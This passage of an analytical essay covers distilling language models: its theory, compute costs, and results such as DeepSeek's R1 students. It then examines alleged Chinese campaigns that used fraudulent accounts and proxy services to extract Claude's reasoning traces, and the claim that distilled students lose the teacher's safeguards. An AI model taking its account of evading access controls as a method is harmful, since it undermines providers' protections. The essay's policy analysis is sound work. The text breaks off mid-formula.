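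Training on a teacher's text gives the student less information per example than training on its probabilities, but the goal is the same. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the teacher writes "so" 70% of the time and "but" 30% of the time. A student with access to the probabilities gets both figures at once. A student trained on text gets only one of the two words per example, but over many similar examples "so" appears about 70% of the time, and the student's loss is lowest when its own probabilities match that rate. Lambert derives this from the identity H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where H(p, q) is the average fine-tuning loss on the teacher's text, H(p) depends only on the teacher, and KL(p‖q) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Minimising the loss therefore minimises KL(p‖q). A company that sells text but withholds probabilities makes distillation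 less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

### From 32 billion weights down to 1.5 billion

The best-known examples are DeepSeek's six student models, which were open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama families. DeepSeek trained them on the same roughly 800,000 examples as R1 itself, going through the data two or three times, and did no further training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, about 395,000 of the examples were mathematics and 211,000 were code. The average example had 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion.

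| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

MATH-500 is a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's. Epoch AI describes these models as distilled in the strict sense, with access to R1's probabilities. But DeepSeek's account mentions only supervised fine-tuning on the examples, so another developer with the same text could have done the same.

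DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-weight student could have learned as much without the stronger model's answers. It gave the same Qwen base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, or about 5 million attempts at problems. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, well below the distilled version. For a model of this size, distillation took less compute and worked better than reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek adds that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

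The smaller students lost more in some subjects than in others. The 1.5-billion-weight student easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but solved about half as many problems in a programming test. It was also far behind GPT-4o in science, scoring 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%. Size may not be the only reason for these differences, as DeepSeek built its two smallest Qwen students on versions that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics.

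Epoch AI sees something similar in OpenAI's "mini" models, which it takes to be distilled from larger ones. People comparing answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. According to the essay, it would be surprising if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

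### A cheap step on top of an expensive one

The formula from the first section gives the cost of training a student. One pass over 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-weight model takes about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations.

A single H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 530 hours for one pass, so eight could finish it in under three days. The pass would cost about $1,100 at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek's two or three passes would cost two or three times as much, which a university department can afford.

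The stronger model's answers cost more than training the small model on them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that producing the fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000. An outsider buying 4.3 billion tokens at R1's launch price of $2.19 per million would have paid about $9,400. The same number of tokens would have cost nearly $260,000 at OpenAI's o1-preview price of $60 per million, and the buyer would not have received the raw reasoning traces.

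Distillation takes far less compute than pretraining. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-weight version, that is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 4,500 times as many as one pass over the distillation data and slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Because Alibaba gave its model away, DeepSeek needed very little compute to train its students, but they still relied on pretraining by a company with access to a lot of chips.

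Claims about the compute saved by distillation often leave out the compute used to pretrain the smaller model. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* that creating a distilled model with 8 billion weights is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training the ordinary version. But the distilled model is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model, so its total should include the compute used to pretrain that base model. They also make two smaller errors that largely cancel out. They assume 750 tokens per example, when DeepSeek's own average was 5,355, and they count all of the teacher's 685 billion weights, although it uses only 37 billion on each token.

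### How few examples are enough

In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) tested how little data a student model needs. They collected about 59,000 questions, along with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when a program added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to end its reasoning.

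The choice of examples mattered a lot. Training on a random 1,000 examples from the same pool gave a score of 36.7% on AIME, and training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the scores for the chosen 1,000 and the full set differed by one problem.

The thousand solved problems probably taught the model to work at length and check its steps, using knowledge it had mostly gained in Alibaba's pretraining. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model mathematics. s1 is therefore better evidence of Qwen2.5's quality than of the power of distillation. More data does help, but with diminishing returns. DeepSeek's student of the same size reached 72.6% with 800 times as many examples. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, trained an 8-billion-weight student on 400,000 questions with a teacher's answers and got 60% on AIME 2024. Its *On-Policy Distillation* extrapolates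 from those results and estimates that reaching 70% would take about 2 million questions.

A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had distilled o1 by November 2024, before R1 existed. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and trained Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 Chinese and English examples. In a mathematics experiment from the same project, a 72-billion-weight Qwen model trained on o1's solutions solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview. The one-problem difference is within the noise, but the Qwen model had roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. The researchers were uneasy about how simple this was and warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work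 and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### Style without ability

These successes seem to contradict a well-known result from 2023. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had copied ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure without its accuracy, and they had barely improved on tests of knowledge and programming. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help, and starting from a better base model helped much more.

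Later student models probably did better mainly because they were trained on reasoning traces. In 2023, student models were trained on questions and polished answers, without the steps in between. Learning that the answer to one hard problem is 204 doesn't help a model solve the next one. A trace breaks the solution into hundreds of small steps. A decent base model can almost do many of these steps already, and the same kinds of steps appear in other problems.

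But other things changed too. DeepSeek used nearly thirty times as much text as the largest 2023 experiment, and kept only reasoning examples that ended in a correct answer. The students also started out much better. Meta had trained the first 13-billion-weight Llama on about 1 trillion tokens, compared with up to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Nobody has cleanly separated these effects. The 2023 finding probably still holds for factual knowledge, because a reasoning example shows how to use facts but contains only the few that its problem needs.

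### Mistakes the teacher never makes

A student trained on a teacher's text practises only in situations that the teacher got itself into. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier words, including its mistakes. Taboga illustrates the problem with a simple calculation. If the student has a small probability ε of leaving the teacher's path at each step, the probability that it does so at least once in T steps is

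1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε at 0.1%, this probability is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Once the student leaves the path, it has no training in how to get back. It can go wrong at any of T steps, and each mistake can spoil up to T later steps, so the expected number of bad steps can rise with ε × T². Training the student on its own attempts could reduce this to about ε × T, at least in the idealised setting that Lambert borrows from research on imitation learning.

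This argument describes a worst case. R1's traces include many false starts and corrections, so its students learn something about recovering from errors, and the 32-billion-weight student still solves most AIME problems even though it writes very long answers. The argument is more worrying for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. If an agent deletes the wrong file at step 40, it has to carry out the remaining steps in a situation that may not appear in the teacher's examples.

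On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempts and the teacher grade them, token by token. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab uses, the score for each token is

Aₜ = log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the student chooses a token to which it gave a probability of 50% and the teacher gives 1%, the score is log 0.01 − log 0.5 = −3.9, and training makes that choice less likely. If the student gave it 40% and the teacher 80%, the score is +0.7. The student gets feedback on every token, so it can learn where it went wrong in a problem, which it can't do in ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward for the whole attempt.

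This scoring also penalises different errors. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, which a small model may not have the capacity to cover. Scoring the student's own text penalises it for writing things the teacher wouldn't, so it can learn just one good way of answering, usually at the expense of variety.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) compared older methods with several versions of on-policy distillation, in which students train on their own attempts. The teacher had about 3 billion weights and the students had 77 to 800 million. On-policy distillation improved the students about twice as much as older forms of distillation in summarisation and arithmetic, and 1.7 times as much in translation. Alibaba later applied the method to a reasoning model. Thinking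 Machines Lab cites Alibaba's results for an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 student, which had reached 55.0% on AIME 2024 by learning from a teacher's text. Reinforcement learning raised this score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

Outsiders can't easily use this form on a closed model. It requires the probabilities that the teacher assigns to text another model has written, and commercial APIs rarely provide them. A developer can have a closed model score each attempt out of ten, but that gives only one number per attempt, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The method is therefore most useful to companies that already have strong models or use an open-weight teacher. Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). DeepSeek similarly used separately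 trained experts as teachers for its V4-Pro.

### The best teacher is often not the best model

The most thorough public test suggests that the strongest model available is not necessarily the best one for a developer to copy. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find a good recipe for reasoning data. The resulting dataset, OpenThoughts 3, has 1.2 million examples and about 10 billion tokens, more than twice as many tokens as DeepSeek used. A 7-billion-weight student trained on it solved 53% of AIME 2025, about 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's student of the same size.

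"OpenThoughts: Data Recipes for Reasoning Models" reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher on several of the target benchmarks. Collecting 16 answers to each question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset, and filtering out wrong answers made little difference. This last result suggests that student models learn a good deal from the reasoning steps, even when the final answer is wrong.

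Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025 with its training data and code, builds on this work. The team fine-tuned its reasoning models on traces from several open-weight models, including examples based on OpenThoughts 3. It then gave them pairs of answers, one from Qwen3-32B and one from a Qwen model about fifty times smaller, and trained them to prefer the better one. Fine-tuning on the better answers alone had made Olmo worse. By then Olmo seems to have had little left to gain from imitating Qwen3-32B directly, but the contrast between a good and a bad answer was still useful. The team finished with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but treats this as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, since the recipe had many other parts.

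Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that both teams have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. A smaller, less obvious teacher often works better, and nobody has fully explained why. One plausible reason is that a student learns little from text to which it assigns very low probability, and the strongest models may skip steps that a weaker model needs.

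If this holds generally, cutting off access to the best American models would hurt Chinese developers less than one might expect, because good teacher models are already free to download. The exception may be subjects that only the best models can handle. Lambert gives the example of research-level physics, where American models are far ahead and a set of their answers could give a follower a useful start. He also thinks distillation is becoming less important overall. A typical fine-tuning set has around a million questions, and after training on it, a developer still has to generate and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a larger share of final performance.

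### How common the practice is in China

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for its November 2026 report. It found that distilling American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Some companies have built software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare training material for smaller domestic models.

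Most of the examples are modest. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material, then trained small Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o, by then nearly two years old, to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to teams short of compute because they can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it many times.

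AsiaOne's version of the report doesn't give the number of documents that involve American models or the amount of text the developers collected. It therefore shows that the practice is widespread but not how much it matters, which Washington and people close to the Chinese developers disagree about. Published documents are also unlikely to reveal much about the covert, large-scale collection that American companies have alleged.

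The Chinese government openly supports distillation as a technique, but Reuters found no document in which it tells companies to distil American models. In January 2026, eight agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that encourages model training, fine-tuning and distillation. The stated aim is to make AI cheaper and easier to deploy in factories. A small student model that does a few tasks well is good enough for that purpose.

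## The extraction campaigns against American models

Between February and September 2026, American companies and security agencies accused eight Chinese companies of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Distillation is an ordinary technique, but the accusers say these companies did it without permission. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to its model, Claude, in China. According to the accusers, the Chinese companies got in through false accounts and proxy services, which resell access and hide the real user. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, the only one of the three to publish counts for named companies.

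### The first accusations

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI began to suspect DeepSeek and opened an investigation with Microsoft. It set out its case in a memo to the House committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo's Reuters report on the memo, OpenAI had linked accounts to DeepSeek employees and found that they had written code to collect model outputs automatically. OpenAI believed DeepSeek was gathering training material for the next version of R1, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI traced most of the distillation on its platform to China and a little to Russia. Neither report gives the number of requests.

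Google published its findings on the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce the reasoning of Google's Gemini model in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. It blamed companies and researchers around the world, named no Chinese developer, and said it had not seen government-backed hacking groups attack its models directly.

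Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, attributes more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting, and saw it move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

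On 23 April the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying, in a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic says the largest campaign yet had begun the day before. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a 10 June letter to two senior senators, in which Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

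### The September disclosures

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also say, more plainly than the American companies had, that they consider distillation the core of these developers' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

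Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out two days later and covers seven companies. Five are also in the advisory. The other two are Xiaomi, best known for its phones, and SenseTime, which became known for image recognition. The table gives all of Anthropic's counts, with daily averages for those that have dates.

| Company | Published | Period covered | Exchanges | Average per day |
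|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
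| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | September | – | No count | – |

These figures can't be meaningfully added together, because they cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months and each is a minimum. Alibaba's two counts also overlap, since 36 of the 45 days in the June letter fall between May and July. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, gives a headline total of 44.8 million for the earlier disclosures, but its own figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million.

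The daily averages are more informative than the totals. DeepSeek's total for July is about half of Moonshot's for the whole summer, but DeepSeek was sending more than three times as many requests a day. If the June letter's count was complete, Alibaba must have made at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times its earlier rate. Either Alibaba sped up around the time Anthropic accused it, or Anthropic had missed much of the earlier traffic.

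The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a developer learned. An agent that repairs a program may need a new request for every command it runs. At 50 requests per task, 151 million exchanges would cover about 3 million tasks, which is still far more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its student models. Some exchanges add no new answers to the collection. Zhipu made more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June, but it used most of them to clean up material it already had.

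### What the companies wanted from Claude

Anthropic reports that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all collected reasoning traces. These are better training material than polished answers but scarcer, because Claude normally shows customers only a summary of its reasoning. Alibaba, according to Anthropic, turned the traces into examples for supervised fine-tuning and used them for three generations of Qwen models. In the campaign Anthropic described in February, DeepSeek had also asked Claude to write out plausible reasoning for answers that already existed. The original model may have reached those answers another way, but a student model can still learn from the reconstructed steps if they are sound.

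Coding and agent work attracted the most traffic. Moonshot wanted examples of tool use, data analysis and computer use, in which a model operates software through the screen. MiniMax concentrated on coding agents. Alibaba wanted long software tasks and kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. Training on transcripts of Claude's work can avoid some of the slow checking that had held R1 back in software engineering. The transcripts contain the commands, error messages and corrections, so the student model can also learn how to recover from mistakes. But they only show recovery from Claude's mistakes, and a weaker student will make different ones.

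A developer can also use a strong model as a grader in reinforcement learning. No simple program can score a business letter or a legal summary, but the developer can give Claude a list of criteria and use its score as the reward. The developer's model learns from Claude's judgement without copying its sentences. Anthropic found DeepSeek doing this in the earlier campaign of 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek scored 512 attempts per step when it trained R1-Zero, so even if every exchange had graded one attempt, the campaign would have covered fewer than 300 of the 10,400 steps in that training. DeepSeek may instead have been training its own grader or testing the idea.

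Reinforcement learning needs large numbers of tasks, and several companies used Claude to create them. Zhipu had it write problems, solutions and tests. Xiaomi had it use saved conversations to rebuild the software environments its users had been working in. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu also built hacking puzzles from public records of software flaws, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. Tasks may be the most durable thing a developer can get from a teacher model. If a task has an automatic test, the student model can practise on its own attempts and is no longer limited to what the teacher can do, although the developer still has to supply the chips for that practice.

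Finally, some companies used Claude as a research assistant. Alibaba used it to work on model architecture and on internal software for developing models. SenseTime had it write distillation software and monitor training runs. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development. This isn't really distillation, because no student model has to learn from the answers, and American engineers use Claude the same way every day. But it supplies some of the engineering skill that papers leave out, and a developer short of experienced staff may gain more from it than from another million transcripts.

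DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics, a purpose that had little to do with catching up.

### A market in other people's conversations

A developer can buy records of other people's conversations with Claude instead of questioning Claude itself. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that serves Chinese students, professors, programmers and hobbyists who want American models and can't buy them openly. They pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some proxy operators can charge so little partly because they also sell their customers' requests and Claude's replies to companies that train models.

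The records give buyers real problems from people who cared enough to pay for an answer. These would be hard to invent, because a researcher writing prompts for Claude has to guess what users will want. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of this kind from data vendors. The table has no count for SenseTime because purchased conversations reach Anthropic as traffic from other people. Anthropic's figures could therefore miss a lot of distillation.

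Uren notes that some proxy services charge for a leading model and quietly send the requests to a cheaper or open-weight one. A company that trains on records from these services may be distilling a model it could have downloaded for free.

Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's, and Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax set it up to harvest conversations. The link to MiniMax would be important if true, but the choice of models is weak evidence of the motive, because customers of a grey-market service mostly want models they can't get elsewhere.

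### Customers who didn't know they were using Claude

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent their own customers' requests to Claude. Customers who believed they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model received Claude's answers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek relayed requests from selected users who had connected its models to programming tools. Xiaomi instead answered its users with its own MiMo models and later replayed the saved conversations through Claude to produce better training data.

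Relaying appeals to a developer for the same reason as buying transcripts, and it also gives the customer a good answer. It might have saved chips too, since Moonshot had too few to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3, but 30,000 requests a day wouldn't have saved many. If those ten days were typical, these requests would have made up only about an eighth of Moonshot's average daily traffic to Claude that summer, so most of the traffic must have had another source.

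The customers lost control of their data. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes is affiliated with China's military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords. DeepSeek passed on requests from someone handling data for an agency of the Russian defence ministry, along with working credentials for a government database. It also passed on requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau.

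Xiaomi's conversations contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users had reached Xiaomi's models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic had no indication that any of the data belonged to Americans.

All of this information reached Anthropic, an American company, which studied it closely enough to describe the senders in public. The proxy services in between could have kept copies too. Anthropic thinks the practice probably breached privacy law and the Chinese companies' own terms. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reports that China's internet regulator is investigating both companies over the potential leaks.

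### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. For the February cases, it compared network addresses, data attached to the requests, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. With MiniMax, it checked the timing of the traffic against the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

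This is fairly good evidence of who sent the requests, though the proxy services make attribution less certain. One network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator could easily attribute some of that traffic to the wrong company. Anthropic also can't directly see what happens to an answer after it leaves Anthropic's servers. Sometimes the purpose is clear from the requests, as when SenseTime had Claude write the distillation software. Where it isn't, the conclusion that the answers Alibaba collected improved Qwen is partly an inference.

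Outsiders can't check the counts because only Anthropic has the logs. SCSP, which is sympathetic to the accusations, labels the figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. Just Security argues that OpenAI's memo corroborates Anthropic's account. The memo does so for DeepSeek, since the two companies separately traced suspicious accounts to DeepSeek staff, but it adds nothing about MiniMax or Alibaba.

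The agencies' advisory probably draws on more than Anthropic's logs, since it includes StepFun, which Anthropic had not accused, and gives details about GPT, Gemini and Grok. But the agencies don't explain how they got their information, and Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. The two accounts of the same five companies may therefore rest partly on the same evidence, which would make the advisory weaker as outside confirmation.

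Some of the advisory's details are also wrong or careless. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may mean the later versions, but two of the twelve, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September of that year, after the period the agencies give. The agencies also include gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though it is an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence.

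The agencies and Anthropic don't quite agree about Moonshot either. NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had made a similar accusation in July, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. But Anthropic's report links Moonshot mainly to the older Opus models and describes only Zhipu as having tried Fable. Moonshot also had little time to use Fable, because Anthropic had to switch it off worldwide after the US government restricted it on 12 June, and announced its return only on 30 June, about two weeks before Moonshot released K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in post-training, but could hardly have built the model on them.

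The evidence in the advisory falls well short of showing that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development, and the volume of tokens alone can't settle the question. "Billions of tokens" is a small amount compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. But the fine-tuning data for R1's student models came to only 4.3 billion tokens, so a few billion well-chosen ones could matter a great deal in post-training.

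The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the data acquired through distillation. The figure omits a lot, but that data is probably a small part of what is missing. Even at o1-preview's high price, 4.3 billion tokens would have cost about $260,000, less than 5% of that figure. The large omission is the money American companies spent to build the teacher models, which DeepSeek did not have to pay.

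### Anthropic's interests

Anthropic had reasons to publicise the campaigns, since it has long supported export controls on chips and R1 had made those controls look ineffective. In February, it argued that the Chinese companies' progress did not show that the controls had failed, because that progress depended in significant part on American models. It added that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthen the case for controls. This second argument is stronger for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning, which takes so few chips that no export rule will prevent it.

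Anthropic's commercial interest is harder to determine. In June, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked the finance professor Jay Ritter how investors would take the news. Ritter said they might come to see Anthropic as a strategic asset in the rivalry with China, or doubt that it could stay profitable if others could copy its work. He expected the doubt to weigh more. If he was right, Anthropic was publishing something that could hurt its share price, which makes outright invention less likely but doesn't rule out generous counting.

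### The replies from China

China's government denies the accusations without discussing their details. The Ministry of Commerce responded first, after American officials accused Moonshot over Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that on 9 September, the day after the advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance.

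The flat denial can't be right as it stands, because Chinese researchers, including some from Alibaba, have published papers about distilling American models. The ministry's claim that the technique is common is more defensible, but it doesn't address the charge about false accounts. The agencies' claim that Beijing probably knew is no better documented, and even if Beijing did know, that wouldn't show that it ordered the practice.

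The companies have said little that can be checked against Anthropic's account. DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo in February, and neither did Alibaba when asked about the letter in June. Alibaba reportedly banned its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July. TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* reports that the company considered it a security risk, after it emerged that Anthropic was tracking markers that showed which users were in China. The ban suggests that Alibaba employees had been using Claude Code, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China, but it isn't evidence that they used it for distillation.

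Staff at several of these companies probably used Claude in bulk and against its terms. The precise counts are less certain, and the claims about how Claude's answers helped particular models are the least certain.

### Do safeguards carry over to the student?

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that a distilled model acquires the teacher's abilities without its protections. In a memo to Congress, OpenAI said only that safeguards are often lost, but by September, Anthropic was saying without qualification that they do not transfer. Anthropic also reported that in its own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. It gives no figures for this, but the result is plausible because a model that reasons better in general will probably reason better about these subjects too.

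Part of the claim is true almost by definition, because some of Claude's protections are separate programs that check requests and block accounts, and a student model can't learn those from Claude's answers. A student would learn Claude's tendency to refuse certain requests if the training data contained enough refusals, but a company collecting solved programming tasks has no reason to keep conversations in which Claude declined to help.

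The developer can still add its own safety training, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded harmlessness in the last round of R1's training. So it is mostly the developer who decides whether the student has safeguards, and a developer who has never used Claude makes the same decision. Distillation makes the decision matter more by making the student more capable. Zhipu is the most worrying example, if Anthropic is right that it sought hacking skills in particular and abandoned Fable for other models because it judged their cyber safeguards to be weaker.

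## Open-weight models in a Chinese military project and in American products

A Chinese developer who wants Claude's answers has to pay for them and get around Anthropic's access limits, but can download an open-weight model directly. The download contains the weights produced by another company's training run, which Claude's answers and published papers don't include. Chip controls exist largely to make such weights hard to obtain, so releasing them openly weakens the controls more directly than publishing a paper does.

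### What a download replaces

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026, shows how much compute can come with a file. Moonshot had trained its predecessor, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. It then trained the model on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, according to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The model uses 32 billion weights on each token, so pretraining took roughly

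6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

This would take a single H100 about 4 million hours, or $8 million at $2 an hour. Anyone who downloads K2.5 gets the result for free, along with the benefit of Moonshot's experiments and post-training, which the $8 million doesn't include.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on machines with no internet connection, fine-tune it, or strip out its safeguards. It is also a better teacher for distillation than a closed model of the same quality. Its probabilities for every token are available, which on-policy distillation requires, and nobody can cut off access to it. Many open models come with licence conditions, but the company that set them rarely finds out who has broken them.

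### ChatBIT

The best-known military example is ChatBIT, a chatbot that six Chinese researchers built on Meta's Llama. Two worked at the Academy of Military Sciences, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others at two civilian universities in Beijing. Their paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), describes a tool for intelligence work with public sources. The researchers thought existing language models invented too many facts for this work, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them.

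Fine-tuning of this kind is cheap. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington, cites the ChatBIT paper when he describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a crucial method for customising Llama. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

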